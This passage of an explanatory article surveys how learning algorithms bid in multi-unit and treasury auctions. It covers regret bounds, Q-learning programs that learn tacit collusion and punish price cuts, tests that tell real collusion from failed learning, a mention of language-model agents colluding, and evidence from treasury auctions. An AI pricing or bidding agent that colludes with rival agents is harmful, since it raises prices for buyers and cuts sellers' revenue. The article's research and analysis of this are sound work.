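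Potfer and Perchet identify several situations in which uniform pricing is easier to learn under bandit feedback, provided that the rivals' bids are random draws:

- A buyer who wants only one unit has nothing to learn. Bidding its value is always best, so its regret is zero.
- A buyer who wants two units can bid its value for the first and has to learn only the second bid. Its regret grows as T^(1/2).
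- Regret also grows as T^(1/2) when the rival bids that matter for different units fall in separate price ranges, because the learner can keep its own bids apart at no cost.
- The same rate holds when each rival wants one unit and all of them draw their bids from the same distribution. Seeing one of their bids then helps the learner estimate the others.

In all four cases, regret under pay-as-bid still grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 464 after 10,000 auctions, compared with 100 if regret grew as T^(1/2).

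These results are for the first-rejected-bid rule, but most of the official auctions described earlier use the last-accepted-bid rule, under which the advantage for a buyer of one unit disappears. Potfer, Baudry and colleagues consider rivals who bid the maximum for all but one of the units. If the learner wins the remaining unit, its own bid is the last accepted and sets the price, so it is effectively in a pay-as-bid auction for a single unit.

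The auctioneer can also help bidders learn more by publishing more information. Several European electricity markets, including Germany's and France's, reveal all the winning bids. Potfer, Baudry and colleagues show that revealing these bids is enough to bring regret under uniform pricing back to T^(1/2).

### Budgets and changing markets

Real bidders' values change from one auction to the next, and their money can run out. *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Golrezaei and Sahoo, 2026) extends the path method to handle both problems under pay-as-bid. Changing values do little harm because the algorithm can use the number of units a schedule won to calculate what that schedule would have earned at any other values.

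A budget is a more serious problem, because money spent today can't be used if prices fall tomorrow. If the budget covers 30% of the most the learner could spend, the algorithm guarantees only about 30% of the best strategy's profit. Golrezaei and Sahoo cite earlier work showing that no algorithm can guarantee a larger share against arbitrary rivals, even in a simple auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

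*Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* (Potfer, Wan and Gruet, 2026) tested two learners on data from a European market for frequency containment reserve (FCR), the electricity capacity that companies keep ready to correct sudden imbalances in the grid. The market links several countries, but a seller in one of them can treat it as an ordinary last-accepted-bid auction.

The test used actual offers from July 2020 to May 2024, with a separate auction for each four-hour block of the day. One learner was designed to learn faster when rivals' bids are stable, and it had lower regret in the more stable blocks. The other, more cautious learner had widely varying results in the two blocks between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., where its regret was sometimes negative.

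Negative regret means the learner earned more than the best fixed schedule. This can happen when the market changes so much that no single schedule suits the whole period. Low regret is then a weak test, because even the best fixed schedule may do badly. The historical offers also stayed the same whatever the learner bid, whereas real rivals might respond.

### What low regret does not guarantee

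Bidders can have low regret whether or not the price is competitive. In the earlier example, two buyers divide three units at a price of zero, and both have zero regret because neither could have done better with another fixed schedule.

When every bidder has low regret, their joint record of bids approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of bids in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid throughout. Every static Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but so are other patterns, so low-regret learners do not necessarily reach a static Nash equilibrium.

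Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, give an example with a single unit sold pay-as-bid. Alice values it at 1 and Bob at 2. In any static Nash equilibrium, Bob wins and pays at least 1. But suppose that they bid as follows, with Bob winning any exact tie:

| Share of auctions | Alice's bid | Bob's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | just over 0 | 0 |
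| 2% | just over 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3% | just under 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11% | just under 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 19% | just under 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 63% | just under 1 | 1 |

Alice wins 4% of the time, and the average price is about 0.91. Bob earns 1.016 per auction on average, while a fixed bid of 1 would earn him only 1. Alice can't gain by switching to a fixed bid either. Bob would earn more if he raised his bid only in the few auctions where Alice wins cheaply, but his regret doesn't count that missed profit because it compares his earnings only with those from fixed bids.

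The losses can be larger. Feldman and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue in such a pattern can be as low as 26% of the second-highest value. Even if nobody bids above their value, the unit can go to bidders with lower values so often that the winner's value averages only 81% of the highest. For pay-as-bid auctions of several units, Galgana and Golrezaei show that the total value is at least about 32% of the greatest possible.

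Bidders with low regret may also ignore useful information. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2026) describes an item that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and two bidders who both know which. They bid 0 when it is worth 0 and 1/3 when it is worth 1, and split the wins equally. Neither could gain by switching to the same bid in every auction, yet the seller receives an average of 1/6 for an item worth 1/2 on average. A bidder who used the information would win every item worth 1 by bidding slightly over 1/3 for it.

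Zhang also finds that the seller's worst-case revenue from no-regret bidders depends on the pricing rule. In a single-unit auction, revenue is always positive if the winner pays its own bid, but it can be zero if the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is the first-rejected-bid rule for one unit.

Low regret permits these worst cases, but particular algorithms may avoid them. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) considers two learners that favour the bids with the best average record so far, in a repeated pay-as-bid auction for one unit. If their bids settle into a stable distribution, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays close to the other bidder's value, but the theorem doesn't establish that the bids will settle.

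## When do learning algorithms collude without being told to?

Unlike the regret-minimising programs in the previous section, Q-learning accounts for how a bid affects later auctions, so it can in principle learn to collude tacitly.

### How Q-learning updates its estimates

If Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, the update after each round is:

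New Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count.

Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Two sellers have been charging a high price, and one seller's program has the same estimate, 6.40, for keeping its price and for undercutting. Keeping the price earns 0.32 and leads to another high-price round, where the best estimate is 6.40, so the estimate stays at 6.40. Undercutting earns 0.36 but leads to a price war, where the best estimate is 6.10. The estimate for undercutting falls to 6.36, even though undercutting earned more in that round.

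Usually the program takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random. Most experiments reduce exploration over time, and how fast they do so can decide the result.

### The experiment that started the debate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program sold one of two similar products, both with a unit cost of 1. Buyers favoured the cheaper product, but some still bought the more expensive one. In the static Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93.

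Each program chose from 15 prices spanning that range and based its choice on both prices from the previous round. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and each program kept an estimate for each of its 15 prices in each of those situations, or 3,375 in all. The programs started by choosing at random and did so less often over time. A session ended when neither program's highest-rated price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

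The researchers measured how much of the gap between the static equilibrium profit and the maximum joint profit the programs captured. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions each, and the average share captured ranged from 70% to 90%. At the settings they examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. It was still 71% when one of two sellers had a quarter of the other's costs.

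High prices could have come from programs that never learned to undercut. To test this, the researchers removed conditions that collusion needs. Programs without access to past prices couldn't react to a price cut, and they priced close to the static equilibrium. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the captured share fell to 16%, and the spacing of the 15 prices could explain about 12 of those 16 percentage points.

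They also forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs carry on as they had learned to. The table shows what happened in sessions where the price had settled at 1.78. The prices are averages, and the profits are calculated from the paper's demand formula.

| Round | Price of the program that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
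| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next round | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.25 |

The rival responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. The first program gained about 0.03 in the round when it cut its price, but lost more than twice that in the next round alone. Across all sessions, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

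After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices before raising them again. Economists call such a response punishment. If the programs had only been drifting back to their resting point, prices should have risen steadily after the cut. In about half the sessions, each program was playing an exact best reply to the other, and the average loss of profit from imperfect replies was only 0.2%.

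The programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, a session took about 850,000 rounds, which is eight years of five-minute auctions or 16,000 years of weekly ones. Prices began to rise much earlier, and an owner could train a program in simulation before using it. But learning to bid schedules is a larger task than learning to bid single prices. With two units and 15 prices, there are 120 possible schedules, so a program that conditions on both bidders' last schedules needs 1.7 million estimates, compared with 3,375 for single prices.

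### Low bids in single-unit auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, used simpler programs whose only information about past rounds was their current estimates. Two of them bid repeatedly for one item worth 1 to each, choosing bids in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. A first-price auction is a pay-as-bid auction for one unit, and a second-price auction applies the first-rejected-bid rule to one unit.

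Equilibrium theory predicts bids of 0.90 or 0.95 in the first-price auction and 0.95 in the second-price auction. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction but only 0.24 in the first-price auction.

The low bids come from a cycle. Suppose both programs bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. One tries 0.25, wins every auction and earns 0.75, so it switches. The other now earns nothing at 0.20 and tries other bids. If it also switches to 0.25, they share the wins again, but each earns only 0.375. The first program's estimate for 0.20 is still 0.40, from when both bid that amount, so it returns to 0.20. Sometimes the other follows, and the cycle starts again.

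The pricing rule matters when the programs bid different amounts. If one bids 0.60 and the other 0.25 in a first-price auction, the higher bidder pays 0.60 and soon learns that bidding 0.30 is better. In a second-price auction it pays 0.25 either way, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz supported this explanation by making the programs try low bids more often, which caused bids to fall below equilibrium in second-price auctions too.

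The cycle also depends on what the auctioneer reveals. If the programs are told their rival's bid after each first-price auction, they can calculate what every other bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once. The first program would then estimate that 0.20 earns nothing against 0.25, so it would not go back to bidding 0.20. With this change, bids rose close to the static equilibrium. Google began telling bidders the minimum winning bid in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules.

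But more information may help bidders that can react to past play. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024) simulated such bidders in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*. Banchio and Skrzypacz report in *Market Design for AI Algorithms* that more detailed information in those auctions tended to raise advertisers' profits and lower the auctioneer's revenue. A program can use the same data both to find its best reply and to detect whether a rival has departed from a low bid.

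The ranking of the two rules may not hold with several units. With one unit, the last-accepted-bid rule is the same as pay-as-bid, so these results favour the first-rejected-bid rule over both. But with two units and two buyers, the first-rejected-bid rule has a static equilibrium at a price of zero, and the programs could stay there without any cycle.

### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

In randomised simulations, Rawat's *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions* (2023) again found lower revenue in first-price auctions, both when the bidders had the same value and when a high value for one made a high value for the other more likely. Other learning methods can give very different results.

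*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared table-based Q-learning with two neural-network methods in three models of price competition. The table-based programs tended to charge the highest prices. The neural-network programs generally settled closer to the static equilibrium, and pairing two different ones made high prices even less likely. A neural-network program quickly earned more when it competed against a table-based program that had already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Kundu, 2024) tested language-model agents in both the pricing game and the first-price auction.

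Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, modelled public procurement, where the lowest bidder wins the contract. Each bidder chooses either a fair price or an inflated one, and the inflated price is profitable only if every bidder chooses it. The table shows how often all the bidders chose the inflated price.

| Program | Two equal bidders | Two unequal | Five equal | Five unequal |
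|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 16% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| Actor-critic | 10% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Upper confidence bound | 58% | 55% | 43% | 8% |

Even the 16% for deep Q-learning is no sign of coordination. If two programs each independently chose the inflated price 40% of the time, both would choose it 16% of the time and both would choose the fair price 36% of the time, which is close to the simulation's 16% and 37%.

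The exception, upper confidence bound, picks the action with the highest plausible payoff and uses no randomness. Two identical copies with the same results therefore make the same choice almost every time. Neither learns what it would earn by bidding low against a high bid, so each in effect compares "both high" with "both low", and "both high" earns more. Rivals that buy the same software could behave almost this way, but differences in their plants, data or starting dates would tend to make the copies choose differently.

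### Collusion or failed learning?

In a follow-up, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call high prices "genuine" collusion if rewards and punishments sustain them, and "spurious" if the programs are simply missing chances to earn more. They show how the programs' method of exploration can produce spurious collusion.

The test market had identical products, a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. The programs had no record of past prices, so they could not punish a rival's price cut. With random exploration, they almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With "optimistic initialisation", they settled on far higher prices. This method starts every estimate above anything the program could earn, so each price it tries earns less than estimated and it switches to another. Exploration stops once the estimates have fallen to realistic levels,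 even if the program tried some prices only while its rival was still behaving erratically.

Random exploration also led to high prices, and to more than 80% of monopoly profit, when the programs could see the last round's prices and put enough weight on future profit. These programs punished forced price cuts. After optimistic initialisation, programs that ignored either the past or the future kept prices high without punishing cuts.

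By this definition, the low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions are spurious. The bidding programs couldn't respond to past bids, started with optimistic estimates and explored little. An owner who noticed the pattern could profit from a better program, but the seller still loses three-quarters of its revenue.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, suspect that much of the apparent collusion in this literature comes from insufficient exploration. They prove that two simple Q-learners that keep no record of past play can get stuck cooperating if exploration fades too fast. Each comes to rate cooperation above competition and then rarely tests that estimate again. If exploration continues at a constant rate forever, the learners do not learn to cooperate.

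Sellers in the paper's simulations choose quantities, which is closer to withholding electricity than setting prices is. Raising the final exploration rate from 0.1% to 1% or 10% reduced cooperation. The apparent collusion disappeared with more sophisticated learners, including actor-critic programs, which use one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. Abada and Lambin (2020) had already suggested imperfect exploration as a cause of high prices in battery simulations.

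Abada and colleagues also found that an actor-critic program consistently earns more than a Q-learner it competes against. This would give a manager a reason to replace the Q-learner, so if everyone in a market keeps using crude programs, that might itself be a sign of collusion.

This criticism does not refute the 2020 result. Programs that had failed to learn would have missed profitable price cuts, but Calvano and colleagues' programs earned within a fraction of a percent of what their best replies would have earned. More sophisticated programs can also collude. The 2023 paper cites work by Frick in which actor-critic programs learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning programs did.

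### A test that separates them

The forced deviation is the most useful test for collusion. A researcher freezes what the programs have learned, makes one of them change its usual bid, and tracks its profit over the next rounds. The researcher should try every alternative bid and keep the most profitable, because a badly chosen one would lose money whether or not the programs were colluding. In a multi-unit auction, the researcher should look for three main results.

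| Profit in the same auction | Total profit once rivals have reacted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Still higher | Failed learning |
| Rises | Lower | Tacit collusion |
| Does not rise | No higher | Static Nash equilibrium |

The last row matters because of demand reduction. In the earlier example, two buyers who value each unit at 10 both bid (10, 0) and pay nothing under the first-rejected-bid rule. Forcing one of them to bid (10, 4) lowers its profit in that same auction, before its rival can react. A researcher who looked only at total profit would mistake this loss for successful punishment by the rival.

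Even a price cut that looks like punishment can be hard to interpret. The 2023 paper cites a finding by Epivent and Lambin that the programs in the 2020 experiment also cut their prices after a rival raised its own. Some textbook collusive strategies respond this way too, but the response is an odd way to discourage undercutting.

High prices can also arise when sellers neither punish price cuts nor, in the usual sense, optimise poorly. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues consider a seller that uses a no-regret learner and a rival that chooses its pricing policy with that learner in mind. Prices can approach the monopoly level even if the rival's policy never responds to anything the learner does, so a forced price cut by the learner would draw no reaction.

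In other cases, high prices plainly result from a failure to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers whose programs run price experiments but ignore competitors' prices. Prices settled at the static equilibrium when the experiments' results were noisy, but could reach the monopoly level when the results were clear.

### Programs that cannot sustain high prices

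Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, ask which learning algorithms avoid collusion by design. When they ran multiplicative weights, the rule behind Brânzei and colleagues' bidding program, for a million rounds in Calvano and colleagues' market, prices fell to the static equilibrium.

Low regret alone doesn't explain this. Nisan and Zerah prove that no-regret learners can also sustain arbitrarily high prices, in a market where buyers must buy from one of two sellers whatever the price. With their simplest settings, each seller's cost is 0 and the static equilibrium price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 990 in the remaining 1%. By their formula, each earns 9.90 per round on average. A fixed price of 8 would win most buyers in every round but earn only about 7.06. Even the best fixed price, about 983, would earn only 9.82,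 so neither seller has any regret.

The paper therefore uses a different condition, which requires a learner to almost stop using an action once another would have done better nearly every time. Formally, an action is δ-dominated if a single other action would have earned strictly more in all but a share δ of past rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that δ-dominated actions make up at most a share ε of its play in the long run.

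Such a learner would break the pattern of 10 and 990. A price of 983 beats 990 whether the rival charges 10 or 990, so both programs would drop 990. After that, 8 beats 10 in every round.

The theorem generalises this chain of reasoning. Any action that is worse than some alternative against everything rivals might do is removed. This may leave other actions with no rival behaviour that would justify them, so those are removed too, and the process repeats until no more actions can be removed. When all players are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they use any removed action shrinks to zero.

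In Calvano and colleagues' market, this leaves only prices near the static equilibrium. The highest available price is 1.97, and the best reply to it is about 1.68, so no seller should charge more than that. If nobody charges more than 1.68, nobody should charge more than about 1.56. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 1.51, then 1.49, and it approaches 1.47. Nisan and Zerah prove that the surviving prices lie within two grid steps of the equilibrium.

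Many standard learners qualify:

- Multiplicative weights, including versions whose learning rate falls over time.
- Fictitious play, which always chooses the best reply to rivals' past behaviour.
- Learners with low swap regret, which compares their profit with what they would have earned by replacing one particular action with another every time they used it. Bob, who let Alice win cheaply in Feldman and colleagues' example, would have high swap regret.
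- Versions of these that run a separate copy for each of a finite number of situations, such as each pair of prices in the last round.

Q-learning can collude because of the δ term in its update, which sets the weight on future profit. The last item shows that access to past prices isn't the reason. A far-sighted Q-learner can keep choosing a high price that earns less than undercutting in every round, because undercutting leads to a situation with a lower estimated value. A domination-avoiding program would have to abandon that high price. This fits the 2020 experiment, where prices fell when the researchers reduced the weight on future profit.

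The guarantee holds only if every player uses such a learner, and it sets no limit on how long prices may take to fall. An owner who expects far-sighted rivals may also prefer a far-sighted program, and Nisan and Zerah accept that their definition will not cover sufficiently clever agents.

### What the theorem leaves open in multi-unit auctions

The elimination theorem covers any finite game, including a multi-unit auction with a fixed set of allowed bids. But elimination narrows the outcomes much less in an auction than in the pricing market. Prices in that market end up near a single equilibrium because every seller always sells something and a better price always earns strictly more.

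Elimination can never remove bids that form a static Nash equilibrium. Buyer 1's equilibrium schedule is removed only if another schedule earns strictly more against everything buyer 2 might still bid, including buyer 2's own equilibrium schedule. No other schedule can do so, because buyer 1's is already a best reply to buyer 2's equilibrium schedule. The same is true with the buyers reversed, so both schedules survive every round.

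The bids of (10, 0) from two buyers therefore survive elimination, and so does their price of zero. If buyers can bid anything from 0 to 10, elimination removes nothing in this auction. Every schedule earns zero against a rival that bids (10, 10), because a buyer either wins nothing or pays 10 for each unit it wins. No schedule can therefore be strictly better than another against all possible rival bids, so the theorem does not rule out any price from 0 to 10.

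Avoiding dominated bids could keep the price at zero. Once both buyers have bid (10, 0) for long enough, bidding (10, 4) would have earned either buyer less in nearly every past auction. A program that avoids dominated bids then has to stop bidding (10, 4) almost entirely, although the second bid of 4 would give the seller some revenue.

The last-accepted-bid rule removes the zero-price equilibrium in this example, but the theorem does not guarantee that learners will reach the competitive price. Bids of (10, 10) block elimination under this rule too, for the same reason.

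Sellers' auctions have the same gap. In the earlier electricity example, offers at the $1,000 price cap and at $20 form a static equilibrium, so eliminating dominated strategies does not rule them out. Even if every owner had to use a domination-avoiding program, an indispensable supplier could still charge the cap.

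## What do treasury auctions and simulated buyers show about the pricing rule?

Auction theory doesn't settle whether a government earns more from uniform pricing or from pay-as-bid, and governments use different rules. Marszalec (2016), in *The Impact of Auction Choice on Revenue in Treasury Bill Auctions*, cites a survey of 48 countries in which 24 sold their debt pay-as-bid, 9 used a uniform price and 9 used both. Treasury auctions show how much the rule matters when experienced dealers bid, but evidence about learning programs comes only from simulations.

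### Who buys government debt

Many governments rely on primary dealers, banks and brokers that commit to bidding regularly at debt auctions and usually resell much of what they buy. The U.S. Treasury expects each primary dealer to bid in every auction for at least an equal share of the debt, which would be 5% with 20 dealers.

*Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the U.S. Treasury Auction System* (Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang, 2017) examines the bids in 975 uniform-price auctions between July 2009 and October 2013, in which the Treasury sold $27.3 trillion of debt. Between 17 and 21 primary dealers regularly took part. Other institutions bid directly or through a primary dealer, which could see their bids. The ranges below cover securities of different maturities.

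| Type of bidder | Share of all the debt bid for | Share of the debt won | Part of its own bid that a typical bidder won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary dealers | 69–88% | 46–76% | about 20% |
| Direct bidders | 6–13% | close to their share of bids | 40–50% |
| Indirect bidders | 6–18% | 17–38% | 70–80% |

Primary dealers won a small part of what they bid for because they offered lower prices, which means they asked for higher yields. On notes, which run for two to ten years, they asked for 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than direct bidders and 11 more than indirect bidders.

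The dealers may have valued the debt less than other bidders did, or they may have shaded their bids to keep the price down, as theory predicts for large buyers. Economists can't tell which from the bids alone, so they estimate what the debt was worth to each bidder.

### Working backwards from a bid to a value

The method assumes that each bidder chose the bids that maximised its own expected profit, then asks what values would make those bids the best choice. Hortaçsu and colleagues do this separately for each auction:

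1. They draw bids at random from those that other bidders submitted, to build many sets of rivals that a dealer might have faced. If the dealer had seen some customers' bids, they keep those fixed.
2. They subtract each set of bids from the supply, which shows how much debt would be left for the dealer at every price.
3. They combine this with the dealer's own bids to find the clearing price each time, and measure how much the price would rise if the dealer asked for more.
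4. They calculate the value at which asking for slightly more would bring the dealer no gain.

Suppose a dealer is bidding for $3 billion of debt and expects to pay 99.90 per 100 of face value. Asking for another $100 million would raise the price by 0.001 on the whole $3 billion. That would cost the dealer $30,000, or 0.03 per 100 of the extra debt. If the dealer stopped at $3 billion, the last unit must have been worth about 99.93 to it.

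By these estimates, primary dealers valued the debt more than other bidders did, but they shaded their bids so much more that they offered lower prices. Bidders' combined profit averaged about 3 basis points of the amount sold. Somaini (2014), in a discussion with the same title as the study, puts the primary dealers' share at 2.3 basis points, or $6.3 billion over the period.

Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that a further 2 basis points of value were lost because some debt went to bidders who valued it less than others did. A perfect auction that left bidders no profit would therefore have gained the Treasury at most about 5 basis points, or $5 on every $10,000 of debt. That is far less than the revenue lost in the small theoretical auctions, which have equilibria in which the price is zero.

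The estimate assumes that dealers bid independently and well. If they were colluding, the estimate of their values would be wrong. Hortaçsu and colleagues note allegations that dealers shared information about customers' orders. But they also find that auction prices were usually slightly above those in the when-issued market, where traders buy and sell a security before the government issues it. Collusion among buyers should have pushed auction prices down.

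There is better evidence that bidders make mistakes. *Behavioral Biases of Dealers in U.S. Treasury Auctions* shows that large dealers round their bids to convenient yields and submit some bids that they could have improved without raising the price. They make fewer of these mistakes when mistakes are expensive. Software could remove these errors cheaply, even if it learned nothing about rivals.

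### How much has the format mattered?

The cleanest comparison comes from China, where the Chinese Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank, which both issue government-backed bonds, alternated between uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions from 2012 to 2015. *Auction Mechanisms and Treasury Revenue* (Barbosa, De Silva and colleagues, 2021) compares 188 uniform-price auctions with 160 pay-as-bid auctions. The banks sold bonds worth 1.95 trillion yuan, about $291 billion, and announced each auction's format only about three business days ahead.

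To account for changes in the market, the study compared each auction's yield with the previous day's market yield for similar bonds. Depending on the statistical model, pay-as-bid yields were between 0.6 basis points lower and 0.8 basis points higher than uniform-price yields. None of these differences was statistically significant. Even if the largest difference were real, using one format instead of the other for every auction would have changed revenue by about 0.8 billion yuan, or 0.04%. In 1991, Milton Friedman predicted that the U.S. Treasury would save 75 basis points by switching to uniform pricing.

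The banks used only uniform pricing after the experiment, and Barbosa and colleagues found that yields and participation in those auctions had not changed 12 months later. This is evidence against the possibility that switching formats every week or two had given bidders too little time to develop a strategy suited to uniform pricing. The study had no data on individual bids, so we can't tell from it whether different buyers won the bonds under the two formats.

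Elsewhere, researchers have had to predict what would have happened under the format the government did not use. Hortaçsu and McAdams estimated bidders' values in Turkey's pay-as-bid auctions and concluded that switching to uniform pricing would not significantly raise revenue (*Mechanism Choice and Strategic Bidding in Divisible Good Auctions*, 2010).

Marszalec studied 145 Polish pay-as-bid auctions from 2003 to 2007 with two very different models. One assumes that each dealer has its own private value for the debt. The other assumes that the debt is worth the same to everyone but that dealers have different information about its worth. Both predicted that uniform pricing would have raised less:

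| Model | Advantage of pay-as-bid, 52-week bills | Advantage of pay-as-bid, two-year bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Private values | 0.01% | up to 0.66% |
| Common value | 0.11% | up to 1.5% |

The models gave contradictory results in only 7% of auctions, so which model is right affects the size of the result but not its direction. The larger figures would matter to a finance ministry, since 0.66% is 13 times the most that the U.S. Treasury could have gained from any redesign. However, they are predictions about a format that Poland did not use in those auctions.

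Competition probably explains why the differences are usually small. The Chinese auctions averaged about 35 bidders, who together asked for about 2.5 times the amount on sale. With that much unfilled demand, one buyer can do little to lower the price by asking for less. Polish auctions had similar excess demand but only 12 or 13 bidders, so each may have had more influence over the price.

VoxEU's *Selling homogeneous goods* offers another explanation. It reports that, in theory, the two formats raise the same revenue if the seller chooses the best supply and reserve price for each. A government that already sets its supply and reserve price well may therefore gain little from changing the payment rule.

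### Early simulations of bond dealers

Researchers simulated treasury auctions with learning buyers well before the recent work on pricing algorithms. In Koesrindartoto (2004), *Treasury Auctions, Uniform or Discriminatory?*, simulated buyers chose their bids by reinforcement learning and then resold the securities at a competitive price. Uniform and discriminatory pricing led to persistently different outcomes, but those outcomes depended on the market's structure, the buyers' capacity and how they learned. Price swings in the resale market had little effect. Koesrindartoto suggested that such differences could explain why earlier studies of treasury auctions disagreed.

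*Multiagent System Simulations of Sealed-Bid, English, and Treasury Auctions* (Mehlenbacher, 2007) presents a fuller model under Canadian rules, with trading before and after the auction and special obligations for primary dealers. The bidding programs adjusted their bids by impulse balance learning. In the basic form of this method, a bidder that wins but could have paid less lowers its next bid, and one that loses a profitable unit raises it. For most gaps between the prices in the markets before and after the auction, uniform pricing raised less revenue than pay-as-bid.

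Later simulations of this kind varied the number of primary dealers. Pay-as-bid raised more revenue in most market conditions when there were fewer than 13 dealers, while uniform pricing raised more in all conditions when there were more than 14.

The Polish estimates fit this pattern, since about 12 bidders took part and pay-as-bid did better. The Chinese experiment doesn't fit it, because uniform pricing had no detectable advantage with nearly three times as many bidders. Koesrindartoto's results are another reason not to treat 13 bidders as a general threshold, since a different learning rule could change it.

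In Galgana and Golrezaei's simulations of regret-minimising bidders, with three bidders and five units, uniform pricing again raised less revenue than pay-as-bid. The units went to slightly better-placed buyers under uniform pricing, but Galgana and Golrezaei attribute this to how the simulation broke ties.

### Six algorithms in three auctions

*Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Unit Auction design* (Khezr and Taylor, 2024) is the broadest comparison of modern learning methods. Six programs each bid for two units, and the seller offered four, six or eight. Each program received new private values for its units in every auction.

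Two of the programs used Q-learning, one with a table and one with a neural network. Two used policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of bids that have earned good rewards. The last two were actor-critic programs, one of which was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the program's behaviour changes in one update.

Khezr and Taylor tested pay-as-bid, uniform pricing with the first-rejected-bid rule, and the generalized second-price auction. In the last, a winner pays the next-highest bid from another bidder, so different units can sell at different prices. Each program first trained for 100,000 auctions against five bidders that bid at random up to their values. The six programs then competed against each other for another 100,000 auctions.

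PPO earned the most in all nine combinations of auction format and supply. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from about 1% in two of the eight-unit auctions to 79% in the four-unit pay-as-bid auction. In that auction, neural-network Q-learning won the most units but lost money overall because it paid too much for them.

Khezr and Taylor then replaced all six programs with copies of PPO. The table shows the seller's average revenue per auction.

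| Bidders | Units on sale | Pay-as-bid | Generalized second-price | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six different programs | 4 | 17.39 | 17.21 | 16.79 |
| Six different programs | 6 | 16.29 | 15.20 | 13.66 |
| Six different programs | 8 | 14.01 | 8.31 | 6.43 |
| Six PPO programs | 4 | 13.68 | 19.90 | 18.52 |
| Six PPO programs | 6 | 15.83 | 21.45 | 18.94 |
| Six PPO programs | 8 | 12.80 | 17.41 | 16.01 |

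Pay-as-bid raised the most revenue from the mixed group and the least from the PPO programs. The mixed group's four-unit result is less clear than it looks, because uniform pricing raised slightly more in the later auctions, after the programs' bidding had stabilized.

The clearing rule may explain why programs that bid badly lower revenue so much under uniform pricing. With eight units and twelve bids, every winner pays the ninth-highest bid. If a few programs bid far too little for their second units, that ninth bid can be very low, and all eight units sell at that price. Under pay-as-bid, a losing bid has no effect on what the winners pay.

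Uniform pricing was more consistently efficient than pay-as-bid. With mixed programs, the total value of the units to the buyers who won them averaged 87% to 88% of the greatest possible total under uniform pricing, and 83% to 84% under pay-as-bid. With PPO, it averaged 98% to 99% under uniform pricing and 88% to 97% under pay-as-bid.

An auctioneer can't use these results to rank pricing rules by revenue without knowing which programs will bid. If the bidders upgrade their software, the ranking may reverse even though the auction and the bidders' values haven't changed.

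### What these programs had no reason to learn

Khezr and Taylor treated each auction as a complete episode. The programs saw their own values but no record of rivals' past bids, and their training gave no weight to profit in later auctions. The programs therefore could not learn to punish a rival for bidding high, so the experiment does not test whether they would collude in a repeated auction. Low bids could still arise from failed learning, as they did in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions.

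The programs' training reward also differed from profit. A program received the profit divided by the unit's value for a profitable unit, and −0.01 for a unit it lost. These choices can remove the incentive for demand reduction.

Suppose two units are on sale under the first-rejected-bid rule. One unit is worth 9 to a bidding program, and a second is worth another 3. The only other bidder bids 2 and 0. The program can bid (9, 3) and win both units at a price of 2 each, or bid (9, 0) and win one unit for nothing.

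| Bids | Profit | Reward on the first unit | Reward on the second unit | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | 7 + 1 = 8 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| (9, 0) | 9 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

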